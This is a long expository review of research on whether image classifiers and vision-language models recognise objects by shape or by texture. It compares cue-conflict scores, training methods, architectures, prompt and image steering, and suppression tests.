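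One weakness of the experiment is that edge drawings may teach a fragile way of recognising shape. A network that relies on thin, clean lines could fail when noise or blur disrupts them, even if a preference for shape generally helps. The results with stylised edge drawings partly address this weakness, because these drawings improved robustness considerably without any natural texture, though less than stylised photographs did. The researchers found the same pattern with 200 classes, where adding edge drawings to the stylised training raised shape answers from 273 to 337 out of 880 and lowered accuracy on corrupted images from 52.4% to 47.7%.

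Larger comparisons also give little support to the original claim. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in training. Networks with higher shape-bias scores were less accurate on ordinary ImageNet images, as Kim and colleagues later found too. Adversarially trained networks recognised sketches and resisted deliberate attacks best when their scores were near 50%. Among the other networks, those with higher scores were somewhat better at recognising sketches, cartoons and stylised images, but not corrupted photographs.

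Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024), in *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, trained ResNet-50 with 39 alterations to its images, one at a time. Networks with higher scores usually did better on changes of style, such as sketches and silhouettes, and worse on noise and blur. The link between score and style results is partly built in, because cue-conflict images were one of the five style tests. One alteration, which stretched parts of the image as if through uneven glass, raised accuracy on both ordinary and altered images, so improving one doesn't have to lower the other.

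The choice of test images also matters. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification and Segmentation* (2025) measures how well networks perform when only some of the cues remain. These measurements could predict robustness to high-pass filtering, which leaves only fine detail, but results on the paper's own cue-conflict images could not.

The best recent evidence that a preference for shape makes networks more robust comes from the developmental visual diet (DVD). Lu and colleagues report that DVD networks were about twice as accurate as the standard network at the most severe levels of noise, blur and bad weather. Under one strong kind of deliberate attack, accuracy rose from 11% to 39%. The contrast filter contributed most to both robustness and the shape-bias score. But DVD networks also spend much of their training on degraded images, which could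 make them robust whatever cue they prefer. Blur helped mainly against blurred and compressed images, as one would expect if the networks were benefiting from practice. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to raise the preference for shape without degrading the training images, or degrade the images without changing the preference.

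## Scores of vision transformers and large-scale models

Vision transformers and models trained on hundreds of millions of images usually have higher shape-bias scores than ResNet-50, and the highest scores are close to those of people. These models differ from ResNet-50 in architecture, data and training recipe at once, so the reason for a high score is harder to find than in the experiments on training, which changed one thing at a time in the same network.

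### Reference scores

The table lists published scores on the original 2018 images, for comparison with new ones. Morrison, Gilby and colleagues tested 20 ready-made networks in *Exploring Corruption Robustness* (2021). Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues introduced ViT-22B, the largest vision transformer of its time, in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023). Vishniakov, Shen and Liu compared transformers with ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2024). The human score comes from the 2018 experiment, and the remaining scores come from Gavrikov and colleagues.

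| Year | Viewer or model | Shape-bias score | Cue accuracy | Scoring | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | People | 95.9% | – | pooled, 1,200 images | Geirhos and colleagues |
| 2021 | ResNet-50 | 26.2% | – | pooled, 1,280 images | Morrison and colleagues |
| 2021 | DeiT-tiny (transformer) | 29.4% | – | pooled, 1,280 images | Morrison and colleagues |
| 2021 | ViT-large (transformer) | 55.4% | – | pooled, 1,280 images | Morrison and colleagues |
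| 2023 | ViT-22B, 384-pixel version | 87% | – | model-vs-human toolbox | Djolonga and colleagues |
| 2024 | ConvNeXt-Base, supervised | 33.3% | – | average over classes | Vishniakov and colleagues |
| 2024 | ViT-Base, supervised | 39.8% | – | average over classes | Vishniakov and colleagues |
| 2024 | ResNet-50 | 22.3% | 67.3% | pooled, 1,200 images | Gavrikov and colleagues |
| 2024 | CLIP with a ResNet-50 | 20.8% | 71.8% | pooled, 1,200 images | Gavrikov and colleagues |
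| 2024 | CLIP with a large ViT | 60.2% | 81.2% | pooled, 1,200 images | Gavrikov and colleagues |
| 2024 | GPT-4V, answering a question | 47.9% | 69.8% | pooled, 1,200 images | Gavrikov and colleagues |
| 2024 | Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision, answering a question | 64.1% | 82.3% | pooled, 1,200 images | Gavrikov and colleagues |
| 2024 | InternVL-Chat 1.1, answering a question | 68.3% | 89.3% | pooled, 1,200 images | Gavrikov and colleagues |

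The model-vs-human toolbox is software that Geirhos and colleagues released in 2021 for comparing networks with people on the same images.

ResNet-50 has two reported scores, 26.2% and 22.3%, and the number of images counted may explain the difference. Morrison and colleagues describe a set of 1,280 images, which includes the 80 without a conflict. The 22.3% comes from about 180 shape answers and 628 texture answers to the other 1,200. If ResNet-50 also classified 70 of the 80 correctly, and each correct answer counted as both a shape answer and a texture answer, the score would be 250/948, or 26.4%. Including these images pulls every score towards 50%, so ViT-large's 55.4% may be slightly too low.

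### Attention, data or training recipe

Transformers may score higher because attention can combine distant parts of an image from the first layer. Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021), in *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?*, compared four vision transformers with a ResNet. All five were trained on the same data, first a larger version of ImageNet and then the standard one. The transformers had higher shape-bias scores, so differences in training data can't fully explain why transformers score higher.

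*Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) compared networks of similar size. DeiT-small, a transformer with 22 million parameters (adjustable weights), scored higher than ResNet-50, which has 23 million. But transformers usually train on heavily distorted images, and Hermann and colleagues had already shown that training on distorted images raises a ResNet-50's score. Part of DeiT-small's lead could therefore come from how it was trained.

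The wider comparison by Morrison and colleagues weakens the case for attention itself. It included MLP-Mixers, which use fully connected layers instead of attention or convolution to mix information between patches. It also included Swin transformers, which apply attention only within small windows that shift between layers.

| Family | How patches share information | Scores, smallest to largest network |
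|---|---|---|
| Swin | Attention within windows | 25.2%, 27.4%, 36.4%, 40.2% |
| DeiT | Attention over the whole image | 29.4%, 38.3%, 42.3% |
| ViT | Attention over the whole image | 49.1%, 55.4% |
| MLP-Mixer | Fixed mixing over the whole image | 36.9%, 38.6% |

The smallest Swin scored below ResNet-50, and DeiT-tiny, at 29.8%, scored slightly below AlexNet. Both MLP-Mixers scored above all four convolutional networks in the study. These results suggest that combining information across the whole image early on matters more than attention does. That would also explain why, in Hermann and colleagues' results, a ResNet-50 with attention only between neighbouring positions scored no higher than the ordinary version.

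ViT-base and DeiT-base have nearly the same design and 86 million parameters each, but they score 49.1% and 42.3%, so training also affects the score. A low score for Swin does not necessarily mean that it recognises shapes poorly. Kim and colleagues found that Swin had a lower shape preference than a plain ViT on the original images but was more sensitive to shape on REFINED-BIAS, which shows shape and texture separately.

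Vishniakov and colleagues made the most closely matched comparison of convolution and attention. Their supervised ConvNeXt-Base and ViT-Base have 89 and 87 million parameters, need similar amounts of computation, and both reach 85.5% accuracy on ImageNet. Both were pretrained on the larger version of ImageNet. They also compared CLIP versions, trained to match images with captions. The Base CLIP models were trained on the same collection of about 400 million captioned images, and the Large and Huge ones on a collection of about 2 billion.

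| Size | ConvNeXt, supervised | ViT, supervised | ConvNeXt, CLIP | ViT, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 28.1% | – | – | – |
| Small | 31.6% | 35.0% | – | – |
| Base | 33.3% | 39.8% | 45.9% | 46.4% |
| Large | 39.8% | 51.3% | 56.9% | 53.9% |
| Huge | 41.3% | 57.1% | 67.0% | 58.5% |

With supervised training, the transformer scores higher than the convolutional network at every size where both exist. Its advantage at Base size is half a percentage point with CLIP training, and the convolutional network scores higher at the two larger sizes. The effect of architecture therefore depends on the training, and a network built from local filters can score higher than a comparable transformer.

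CLIP training doesn't raise every network's score. The CLIP model with a ResNet-50 scored 20.8%, slightly below an ordinary ResNet-50. In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues tried to find out why CLIP behaves more like people than other networks do. They used CLIP to relabel all 1.3 million ImageNet training images and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels, but it was no more robust than an ordinary ResNet-50. A ResNet-50 trained with CLIP's objective did very badly on distorted images. They concluded that CLIP's advantage came from combining its objective with a transformer. However, these tests measured robustness, not shape preference, and ConvNeXt's later scores show that the architecture doesn't have to be a transformer.

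Language can also increase reliance on shape in smaller experiments. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* used text to guide the training of ordinary image classifiers and tested them on new cue-conflict images made from TinyImageNet. The standard encoders classified mostly by texture, while the guided ones relied markedly more on shape. This result is hard to compare with the scores in the tables because the images are different.

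The clearest evidence that training data influences shape bias comes from training an existing model further on different data. In the test by Gavrikov and colleagues, a large CLIP transformer had a shape bias of 59.8%, while a version with the same architecture, fine-tuned (trained further) on ImageNet, had a shape bias of 32.1%. Cue accuracy, the share of images for which the model's answer matched either the shape or the texture, hardly changed, from 83.8% to 82.8%. As a share of all images, shape answers fell from about 50% to 27%, while texture answers rose from 34% to 56%.

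Training on stylised images raises transformers' scores. Naseer and colleagues trained DeiT-tiny and DeiT-small on Stylized-ImageNet, and the two models scored 87% and 93%, compared with 81% for the ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues trained on such images in 2018. But the two DeiTs reached only 40.5% and 52.5% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Some of the gain from stylised training may come from ignoring texture in the background. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* reports that stylised training raised scores by about as much as removing the background texture did for ordinary networks.

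A higher score also didn't necessarily make a network's mistakes more like people's. Tuli and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT and a ResNet on images with blur, noise, colour distortion and other changes, and both became more shape-biased. The ResNet's errors became less like people's, while the ViT's did not change significantly. They also compared which wrong classes each network chose. On this measure, the original ResNet was closer to people than the original ViT, despite its lower shape-bias score. The score leaves out most wrong answers, so it doesn't reflect this difference.

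### More data and more parameters

In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues tested 52 models trained on about 1 million to 1 billion images. Larger training sets improved accuracy on distorted images more than any change of architecture did. Several kinds of model, including vision transformers and adversarially trained networks, had a stronger shape preference than standard convolutional networks, but none matched people. Despite their stronger shape preference, the adversarially trained networks did worse on many random distortions.

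More parameters can raise the score without more data. Model size and training data often grow together, as they do between the Base and Large CLIP models, but the networks in the supervised columns of the ConvNeXt and ViT table all trained on the same two versions of ImageNet. In those columns, the score rises by 22 percentage points from the Small to the Huge ViT and by 13 from the Tiny to the Huge ConvNeXt.

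Across all 20 networks, Morrison and colleagues report no relationship between the number of parameters and shape bias. VGG-16 has 138 million parameters and scored 16.1%, while DeiT-tiny has 5 million and scored 29.4%. Within the Swin, DeiT, ViT and MLP-Mixer families, however, the larger network always scored higher.

ViT-22B continued this trend, with 21.7 billion parameters in 48 layers. Djolonga and colleagues trained it on about 4 billion images, labelled semi-automatically with 30,000 categories. Training used each image about three times, at 224 by 224 pixels, divided into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. They then fine-tuned three versions on ImageNet at 224, 384 and 560 pixels, and the 384-pixel version had a shape bias of 87% on the cue-conflict images.

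The best resolution depended on the measure of human likeness. The 384-pixel version was also closest to people's accuracy on distorted images, but the 224-pixel version was the most accurate on them, and the 560-pixel version made the most human-like errors. The cue-conflict images are only 224 pixels wide, so enlarging them to 384 pixels adds no detail, but each patch then spans about 8 pixels of the original instead of 14. The score of 87% is therefore for one version of the network at one resolution.

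This score is surprising next to the fine-tuned CLIP's 32.1%, since both networks were fine-tuned on ImageNet. Fine-tuning on ImageNet evidently doesn't always produce a strong preference for texture. The two models differed in size, earlier training data and fine-tuning recipe, and no experiment has fine-tuned both in the same way to separate the effects of these differences.

Larger models do not always score higher. Gavrikov and colleagues tested two CLIP-style models from the EVA series, with about 5 billion and 8 billion parameters. The smaller model scored 65.6% and the larger 58.3%, although the larger had slightly higher cue accuracy.

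Kim and colleagues also tested three large encoders from DINOv2, a family of vision transformers trained without labels or captions on about 142 million images. They left the encoders unchanged, trained a linear classifier on top of each with ImageNet labels, and did the same with three encoders from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. On the original images, all three DINOv2 encoders were significantly biased toward shape, but only one of the OpenCLIP encoders was, while on REFINED-BIAS all six were.

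The researchers attribute the OpenCLIP result to a failure of the original images, because they expected CLIP-style training to favour shape. The result could also be a real effect of the added classifier, which was trained on ImageNet photographs. Fine-tuning a whole CLIP model on those photographs nearly halved its shape answers, and training only a classifier might have a similar but weaker effect. The published comparison consists of significance tests, which show whether an encoder is above or below 50% but not its exact score.

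### How an image generator classifies

An image generator produces a picture from a written prompt, but it can also serve as a classifier. The method is to find out which class name best explains an existing picture. With a diffusion model, which forms pictures by gradually removing noise, it works as follows:

1. The program adds a known pattern of random noise to the cue-conflict image.
2. The model predicts that noise, given the noisy image and a prompt such as "a photo of a cat".
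3. The program measures how far the prediction is from the noise it added.
4. It repeats this for every class name, with many noise patterns and noise levels.
5. The class with the lowest average error becomes the answer.

If ε is the noise the program added and ε̂ is the model's prediction for class c, then

error for c = average of (ε − ε̂)²

Bayes' rule justifies this method. The probability of a class given the picture is proportional to the probability of the picture given the class, multiplied by how common the class is. All 16 classes are equally common in the test, so the best answer is the class that makes the picture most probable. The model's error in predicting noise approximately measures that probability, and a lower error means a more probable picture. If the average error for the cat with elephant skin were 0.112 with "cat" in the prompt and 0.118 with "elephant", the answer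 would be "cat". The method is slow because, with 100 noise patterns for each of 16 classes, the model has to run 1,600 times for one image, while ResNet-50 runs once.

Jaini, Clark and Geirhos tested classifiers of this kind in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (2024). Gavrikov and colleagues, who include Geirhos, describe them as the only models known to match people's preference for shape. The match is surprising because the error is averaged over the whole picture, and texture covers nearly all of each original image.

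The noise itself is one possible explanation. Moderate noise hides wrinkles and fur but leaves large outlines visible, so a diffusion model spends much of its training on pictures with little usable texture. Gavrikov and colleagues report that Jaini, Clark and Geirhos greatly increased the shape preference of ImageNet-trained ResNets by adding similar noise during training and testing. Noise can therefore produce much of the effect in a network that doesn't generate images. Hermann and colleagues had found that noise in training had a smaller effect.

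Another possibility is that generation itself favours shape. An ordinary classifier needs only enough evidence to choose a label, but a generator has to produce a whole object with its parts in the right places. Generators are also trained on very large collections of captioned images, which could contribute as they do for CLIP. The experiment with noisy ResNets supports the noise explanation but doesn't rule out the others.

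*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) studied joint energy models, which are trained both to classify images and to model how probable they are. Before classifying a test image, such a network can alter it in small steps to make it more probable. These steps either moved a cue-conflict image towards its texture or strengthened the preference for shape, depending on how training had weighted the two objectives. Modelling how probable images are therefore doesn't always favour shape.

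### Vision-language models and their encoders

A vision-language model joins a vision encoder, often one from CLIP, to a large language model. A small network converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can process along with the words of a question. Either the encoder or the language model could influence whether the answer follows shape or texture.

Most of the models that Gavrikov and colleagues tested identified images by shape more often than by texture, both in answering the multiple-choice question and in writing captions. Among the models that managed both tasks, shape-bias scores averaged 61.6% on the question and 63.9% on the captions, with cue accuracies of 78.9% and 71.0%.

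The difference is small on average but larger for some models. LLaVA-NeXT 34B scored 56.0% on the question and 66.2% on captions, while Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision scored 64.1% and 63.2%. Four other models couldn't follow the format of the question. Captions from two of them, Qwen-VL Chat and UForm Gen Chat, matched the texture more often than the shape, with scores of 38.2% and 38.8%.

To measure the encoder's influence, the researchers tested 11 of the models' encoders separately, matching each image to the class names as CLIP does. The full models scored between 9.5 percentage points lower and 7.4 points higher than their encoders. Only four of the 11 differences were statistically significant, two in each direction. Most models therefore scored around 60% mainly because their encoders did.

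Individual answers matched less closely than the overall scores. Error consistency between a model and its encoder was at most 78.7% when only shape answers counted as correct. The language model therefore changed many answers, but these changes largely cancelled out in the overall score. Gavrikov and colleagues conclude that the encoder passes on information about both cues and that the language model selects one. Two other models assigned nearly all their confidence to a single answer, as LLaVA-NeXT 7B did.

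The size and training of the language model had little consistent effect. The question scores for LLaVA-NeXT were 59.2%, 57.2% and 56.0% with 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters. Versions of LLaVA trained further on human feedback scored within a point of the versions without it. The caption score for LLaVA v1.5 7B was 61.8% when only the connecting network had been trained, and 61.4% after the language model had learned to follow instructions.

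All these vision-language models date from 2023 and early 2024, and much more capable ones have since replaced them. Within this group, GPT-4V scored only 47.9% on the question, below most of the smaller open models, so general ability is a poor guide to a model's shape preference, and newer models have to be tested directly.

### Steering with the prompt

A person can tell a vision-language model which cue to use. Gavrikov and colleagues replaced the neutral question "Which option best describes the image?" with an instruction to identify the primary shape or the primary texture. The shape instruction often left the shape-bias score about the same. The texture instruction lowered it more, but the models still gave many shape answers.

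The researchers then used a second language model to search for better prompts. It proposed a prompt, received the resulting shape-bias score and cue accuracy, and used them to propose another. For InternVL-Chat 1.1, the search found prompts with shape-bias scores from 49% to 72%, compared with 68.3% for the neutral question. Cue accuracy changed little, so the prompts mostly changed which cue the model followed.

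The prompts could lower the score by about 19 percentage points but raise it by only 4. The search used the same images as the final measurement, so some of these prompts may work less well on other images, though a better search could find prompts with larger effects. The texture instruction's effect probably did not depend on its exact wording, because synonyms for "texture" and "shape" also changed the score. The effects of the texture synonyms varied more, partly because the list included words such as "taste" that make little sense for a picture.

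In the 2018 experiment, people's shape-bias score fell from 96% to about 70% when Geirhos and colleagues told them to ignore the shape. In both people and models, the instruction changed many answers but did not produce a clear preference for texture.

Changing the prompt also shifted a second visual preference, but by less. The researchers combined the coarse patterns of one photograph with the fine detail of another, and measured how often a model named the first. Across the prompts they searched, this rate varied by about 6 percentage points in each of two models, compared with 23 for shape and texture in InternVL-Chat 1.1.

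### Steering with noise and shuffled patches

Changing the image has a much larger effect than changing the prompt. LLaVA-NeXT 7B scored 59.2% on the unaltered images. When Gavrikov and colleagues added random noise to each pixel, which hides fine texture, the score rose to 89.5%. When they cut the images into 28 × 28 patches and shuffled them, which destroys the global shape, the score fell to 8.4%. InternVL-Chat 1.1's scores varied even more, from 91.7% with noise to 6.1% with shuffling.

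Up to a point, weakening one cue increased the number of correct answers for the other. With moderate noise, for example, the model named more shapes and fewer textures, so some images switched from a texture answer to a shape answer. Stronger changes only made one cue unrecognisable. The score kept changing as answers for that cue disappeared, but the model was no longer choosing between two recognisable cues. Cue accuracy fell in both cases.

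The shuffled images help to explain the limits of the texture prompts. LLaVA-NeXT named more textures in the shuffled images than in the intact ones, so it had given shape answers for at least some intact images whose textures it could recognise. An intact outline seems to interfere with naming the texture, as it may for people.

### A preference that depends on the question

InternVL-Chat 1.1 can score 49% or 72% on the same images, depending on the instruction. The score therefore measures the model's choices under a particular instruction, although the word "bias" suggests a fixed property of the model. This is easy to overlook with an ordinary classifier, because its only task is to label the picture.

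The neutral score is still meaningful, because small changes in neutral wording hardly affect it. Gavrikov and colleagues tested LLaVA-NeXT 7B with five neutral prompts, one of which contained only the list of options, and the scores ranged from 59.2% to 60.2%. The model therefore has a fairly stable default, though an instruction that names a cue can change it.

Even a network without language can produce two different labels for the same image. A vision transformer usually has a class token, an extra set of numbers that combines information from the image patches and is used to predict the label. Naseer and colleagues added a shape token to DeiT and trained it to match the outputs of a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images. In DeiT-small, the shape-bias score was 39% for the class token and 47% for the shape token. The class token was more accurate on ordinary photographs, at 75.3% compared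 with 67.7%. Both tokens used the same patches in the same network, so neither score alone describes what information was available to the network.

Comparisons of shape bias between models require the same task and instruction. With the neutral question, InternVL-Chat 1.1 is nine percentage points more shape-biased than LLaVA-NeXT 7B. If one laboratory tested InternVL with the strongest texture prompt and another tested LLaVA-NeXT with the neutral question, InternVL would appear ten percentage points less shape-biased.

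## Whether a preference for texture means reliance on texture

A network's choice between shape and texture in a cue-conflict image doesn't show how badly it would do without one of them. A suppression test measures this more directly. The researcher weakens one cue in ordinary images and records how much accuracy remains:

retained accuracy = accuracy on the altered images / accuracy on the original images

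A network that correctly classifies 95% of the original images and 76% of the altered ones has retained 80% of its original accuracy. If the alteration weakened texture and little else, low retained accuracy suggests that the network relied on texture.

### What remains when one cue is weakened

Burgert and colleagues used 800 photographs, 50 from each of 16 everyday categories, mostly the ones that an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 classified most confidently. They altered each photograph in four ways:

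- Shuffling the pieces of a three-by-three grid disrupts global shape. Each piece is about 75 pixels wide.
- Shuffling a six-by-six grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, also breaks up local shape.
- A bilateral filter weakens texture. It averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour, which smooths fur or brickwork but mostly spares strong edges.
- Conversion to grey removes colour.

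Twenty people saw the images for 200 milliseconds each, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. The researchers added up each network's confidences for all the ImageNet labels in a category and counted the answer as correct only if the total was above 50%. The table gives the retained accuracy.

| Viewer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
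|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, plain training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP with a ViT | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that this reliance may have looked like a texture bias in the 2018 experiment. The two ResNet-50 rows suggest that the architecture doesn't fix this reliance, because a longer and more varied training recipe more than doubled what the network retained after the fine shuffle. Modern training doesn't always have this effect, as EfficientNet's 24% shows.

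The 50% rule makes the networks look somewhat worse than they are. When the researchers took the most confident category as the answer, the plain ResNet-50 retained 36% after the fine shuffle and ConvNeXtV2 retained 75%, almost the same as people. The fine shuffle still harmed each of the three rescored networks more than any other alteration did.

Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, ResNet-50's retained accuracy averaged 62% with weakened texture and 24% after the fine shuffle, and 88% of the classes lost more from the shuffle. The exceptions included corn, zebras, spiders' webs and stone walls, which are largely repeating patterns. Texture mattered more with 1,000 classes than with 16 categories, probably because a network needs finer detail to tell one breed of dog from another than to recognise a dog. The 800 photographs were also unusually easy to classify.

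Weakening one cue at a time can understate how much a network uses it, because the other cues may be enough to classify the image. The researchers therefore weakened two cues together on five collections of ordinary photographs. ResNet-50 kept the most accuracy when mainly shape remained, less when mainly texture remained, and almost none when only colour remained.

### Were the alterations equally strong?

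Shuffling rearranges an object's parts, but it also leaves straight seams between the pieces, which ordinary photographs don't have. Burgert and colleagues tested the effect of the seams by copying two-pixel-wide lines from a shuffled image onto the intact photograph. With a four-by-four grid, the plain ResNet-50 scored 81% with the lines alone and 55% with the full shuffle. With an eight-by-eight grid, it scored 54% and 7%. The seams could therefore account for a large part of the loss, but not all of it.

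The lines explain little of the benefit of modern training, however. On the four-by-four grid, the modern ResNet-50 outscored the plain one by 6 points with the lines alone and by 29 points with the full shuffle.

A fine shuffle also damages texture. The BagNets showed that features only 17 pixels wide can be informative. In a 37-pixel piece, about a third of the 17-pixel windows cross no seam, compared with about three-fifths in a 75-pixel piece. A network that used only features up to 17 pixels wide would therefore also do worse after the finer shuffle, whether those features were beaks or patches of fur.

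Burgert and colleagues checked the alterations with four measurements. Two represent texture (local variation in brightness and the amount of fine detail), and two represent shape (the similarity of edges and of brightness gradients to those in the original). The bilateral filter left 52% of the texture measure and 80% of the shape measure, while the six-by-six shuffle left 100% and 18%. The formulas cap the texture values at 100%, so the shuffle's score doesn't rule out a change in texture from fine detail added by the seams.

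By these figures, the filter removed about half of what it targeted, and the shuffle removed more than four-fifths of what it targeted. A larger loss of accuracy after the shuffle could therefore occur because the shuffle was the stronger alteration. The two measures also have different scales, so they can't be used to make the alterations equally strong.

### Matching the damage

Jiang and colleagues give a simple example of what such measurements miss. Moving an image five pixels sideways sharply lowers its score on the shape measures, although the object is just as recognisable. They therefore propose a common scale, the Semantic Degradation Index (SDI), which estimates how much harder an alteration makes it to separate the categories. The calculation has four steps:

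1. A program divides each image into regions of three sizes and measures patterns of different widths and directions in each region, using a standard mathematical tool called a wavelet transform. No trained vision network is involved.
2. From the unaltered images, it finds up to 15 combinations of these measurements that best separate the 16 categories. Each image becomes a point in this space.
3. It compares the distances between categories with the spread within them.
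4. It places the altered images in the same space and repeats the comparison.

If zᵢ is the point for image i, μₖ the average point for category k, nₖ the number of images in that category and μ the average of all the images, then

between-category scatter = Σₖ nₖ ‖μₖ − μ‖²

within-category scatter = Σₖ Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − μₖ‖², where i runs over the images in category k

J = between-category scatter / within-category scatter

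SDI = 1 − J for the altered images / J for the unaltered images

If J falls from 2 to 1.2, for example, the SDI is 0.4. Suppose a blur and a distortion both have an SDI of 0.4, and a network keeps 70% of its accuracy after the blur and 80% after the distortion. On this approach, the network relies more on what the blur removed.

Jiang and colleagues weakened texture with Gaussian blur and disrupted shape with grid distortion, which bends the image smoothly as if it were printed on rubber. They varied the strength of both and compared conditions with similar SDI values. All five convolutional networks retained less accuracy after blur than after distortion, which the researchers interpret as stronger reliance on texture. The five transformers generally retained more accuracy than the convolutional networks after either alteration.

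The matching may not be what reversed Burgert and colleagues' result. Jiang and colleagues also report retained accuracy at one fixed setting of each alteration, chosen without matching:

| Network | After blur | After grid distortion |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64% | 72% |
| ConvNeXt | 64% | 75% |
| EfficientNet | 75% | 73% |
| InceptionV3 | 67% | 70% |
| MobileNetV4 | 71% | 72% |
| Average of five transformers | 84% | 84% |

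Four of the five convolutional networks already lost more from the blur. The change in alterations therefore explains much of the difference between the studies' results, particularly for shape. ResNet-50 retained 72% after grid distortion, compared with 28% after Burgert and colleagues' fine shuffle. The two studies may have used different trained versions of ResNet-50, but that is unlikely to explain a difference as large as 44 percentage points.

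Grid distortion is probably a weak test of local shape. A bent wheel is still a closed curve with spokes, and a bent beak is still attached to a head, whereas shuffling can cut through both. Blur removes more than texture. Whiskers, spokes and clock hands can disappear along with fur, and in Jiang and colleagues' check, blur left only 57% of the gradient measure of shape. A large drop in performance after blur therefore shows reliance on fine detail, which includes small contours as well as texture.

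The index doesn't fully correct for this, because it rests on handcrafted features. A network may recognise a flamingo by its beak, even if the beak occupies few pixels and barely affects the index. Two details of the method could also favour the researchers' conclusion. The program shrinks each image to 128 pixels before measuring it, which discards some of the fine detail that blur removes, so the index may understate the damage from blur. The wavelet measurements also depend on position, so bending an outline can change them even if the object remains easy to recognise, and the index may overstate the damage from distortion.

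The program also finds its category-separating combinations using the same 800 images that it then alters. With up to 512 intermediate dimensions and only 50 images per category, some of the separation probably reflects chance patterns in those images. Any alteration could then lower J without removing much information about the category. Three other measures of separation gave broadly similar trends, but that doesn't show that different features would give the same result.

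The index is still better than comparing alterations with no common scale. The study makes a good case that Burgert and colleagues' comparison was uneven, but the evidence that convolutional networks rely more on texture than on shape is weaker.

### Is the bias built into convolution?

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann and her co-authors attributed the preference for texture mainly to training. *CNNs Don't See Shape* (Kayyam, 2026), a position paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues instead that texture bias is a structural property of feed-forward convolutional networks and that more data or augmentation won't remove it. On this account, small receptive fields favour local statistics over long-range structure. Pooling, which merges neighbouring activations so that small shifts matter less, discards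 the exact positions that define global shape.

Kayyam tests this with images of 28 by 28 pixels. In training, every square is filled with a grating (parallel stripes) and every circle with dots, so either cue is enough to solve the task. The figures vary in size and position. After training on 5,000 images, the networks face four kinds of test image:

- squares with gratings and circles with dots, as in training
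- squares with dots and circles with gratings
- texture alone, covering the whole image
- shape alone, with the texture neutralised

Kayyam compared a convolutional network, a vision transformer, a multilayer perceptron (a simple network that connects every pixel to every unit) and a convolutional network with sparse activations (only the strongest are kept). All four did almost perfectly when the cues agreed. When the cues conflicted, predictions mostly followed texture, and texture alone gave higher accuracy than shape alone. The network with sparse activations relied more on shape, but this advantage disappeared on textured versions of MNIST (small images of handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing).

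The experiment is useful because it applies a conflict test and a suppression test to the same networks and gets consistent results, but it is a weak basis for a claim about convolution in general. In such small images, a circle differs from a square mainly at the corners, while the texture covers the whole figure. Wolff and Wolff found that networks tend to prefer whichever feature is larger, so the result could come from the relative sizes of the cues. The texture-only images increase the imbalance by filling the frame. Training was also short, at ten passes through 5,000 images in batches of 256, or about 200 weight updates, which may have been enough to learn only the easier cue.

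The multilayer perceptron also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, even though it has no small receptive fields and no pooling. Kayyam included it because any texture reliance it showed would have to come from the data. Its result suggests that these particular images favour texture, whatever the architecture.

Evidence from training also counts against the claim. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that convolutional networks can learn to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture, and training on Stylized-ImageNet makes ResNet-50 follow shape. The features networks rely on also change with the data. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on aerial and satellite images, weakening texture hurt performance much more than it did with ordinary photographs, while colour mattered most on medical images.

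In *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models*, de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues (2026) found that a convolutional network and vision transformers represent texture differently, possibly because of their architectures.

In reply to the training evidence, Kayyam argues that such methods change a network's behaviour but not the underlying mechanism, so the bias returns when the images change. On this view, a network trained on stylised images has learned to ignore texture without learning to represent whole objects. A shape-bias score can't show whether this is right, because it doesn't distinguish an answer based on a cat's ear from one based on the whole cat.

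### Does a shape answer show global shape?

Kayyam considers Baker and colleagues' 2018 cue-conflict images cleaner than those of Geirhos and colleagues, because the texture covers only the object. On 40 of these images, VGG-19's results were nearly even, with the texture label getting a higher probability than the shape label for 23 images and a lower one for 17. The shape label got the higher probability for 14 of the 20 man-made objects but only 3 of the 20 animals.

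Baker and colleagues suspected that local shape explained this difference. A hammer's claw or a trombone's long thin tubes can identify the object, whereas many animals have similar local contours and differ more in their proportions. To test whether VGG-19 used global shape, they showed it 40 outline drawings that people named easily. Its first guess was never correct, and its top five guesses included the correct label for only two drawings. The top five included "envelope" for 19 drawings, perhaps because an envelope is also a white area with thin dark lines.

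The network did much better on 40 black silhouettes, with the correct label among its five best guesses for 20 of them. For outlines of the same silhouettes, that number fell to three. A silhouette and its outline have the same global shape, so a network that recognised global shape regardless of how the boundary was drawn should have done about equally well on both. Making the silhouettes white on black also lowered the number, from 20 to seven, which suggests that unfamiliar surfaces can hide whatever shape information the network has.

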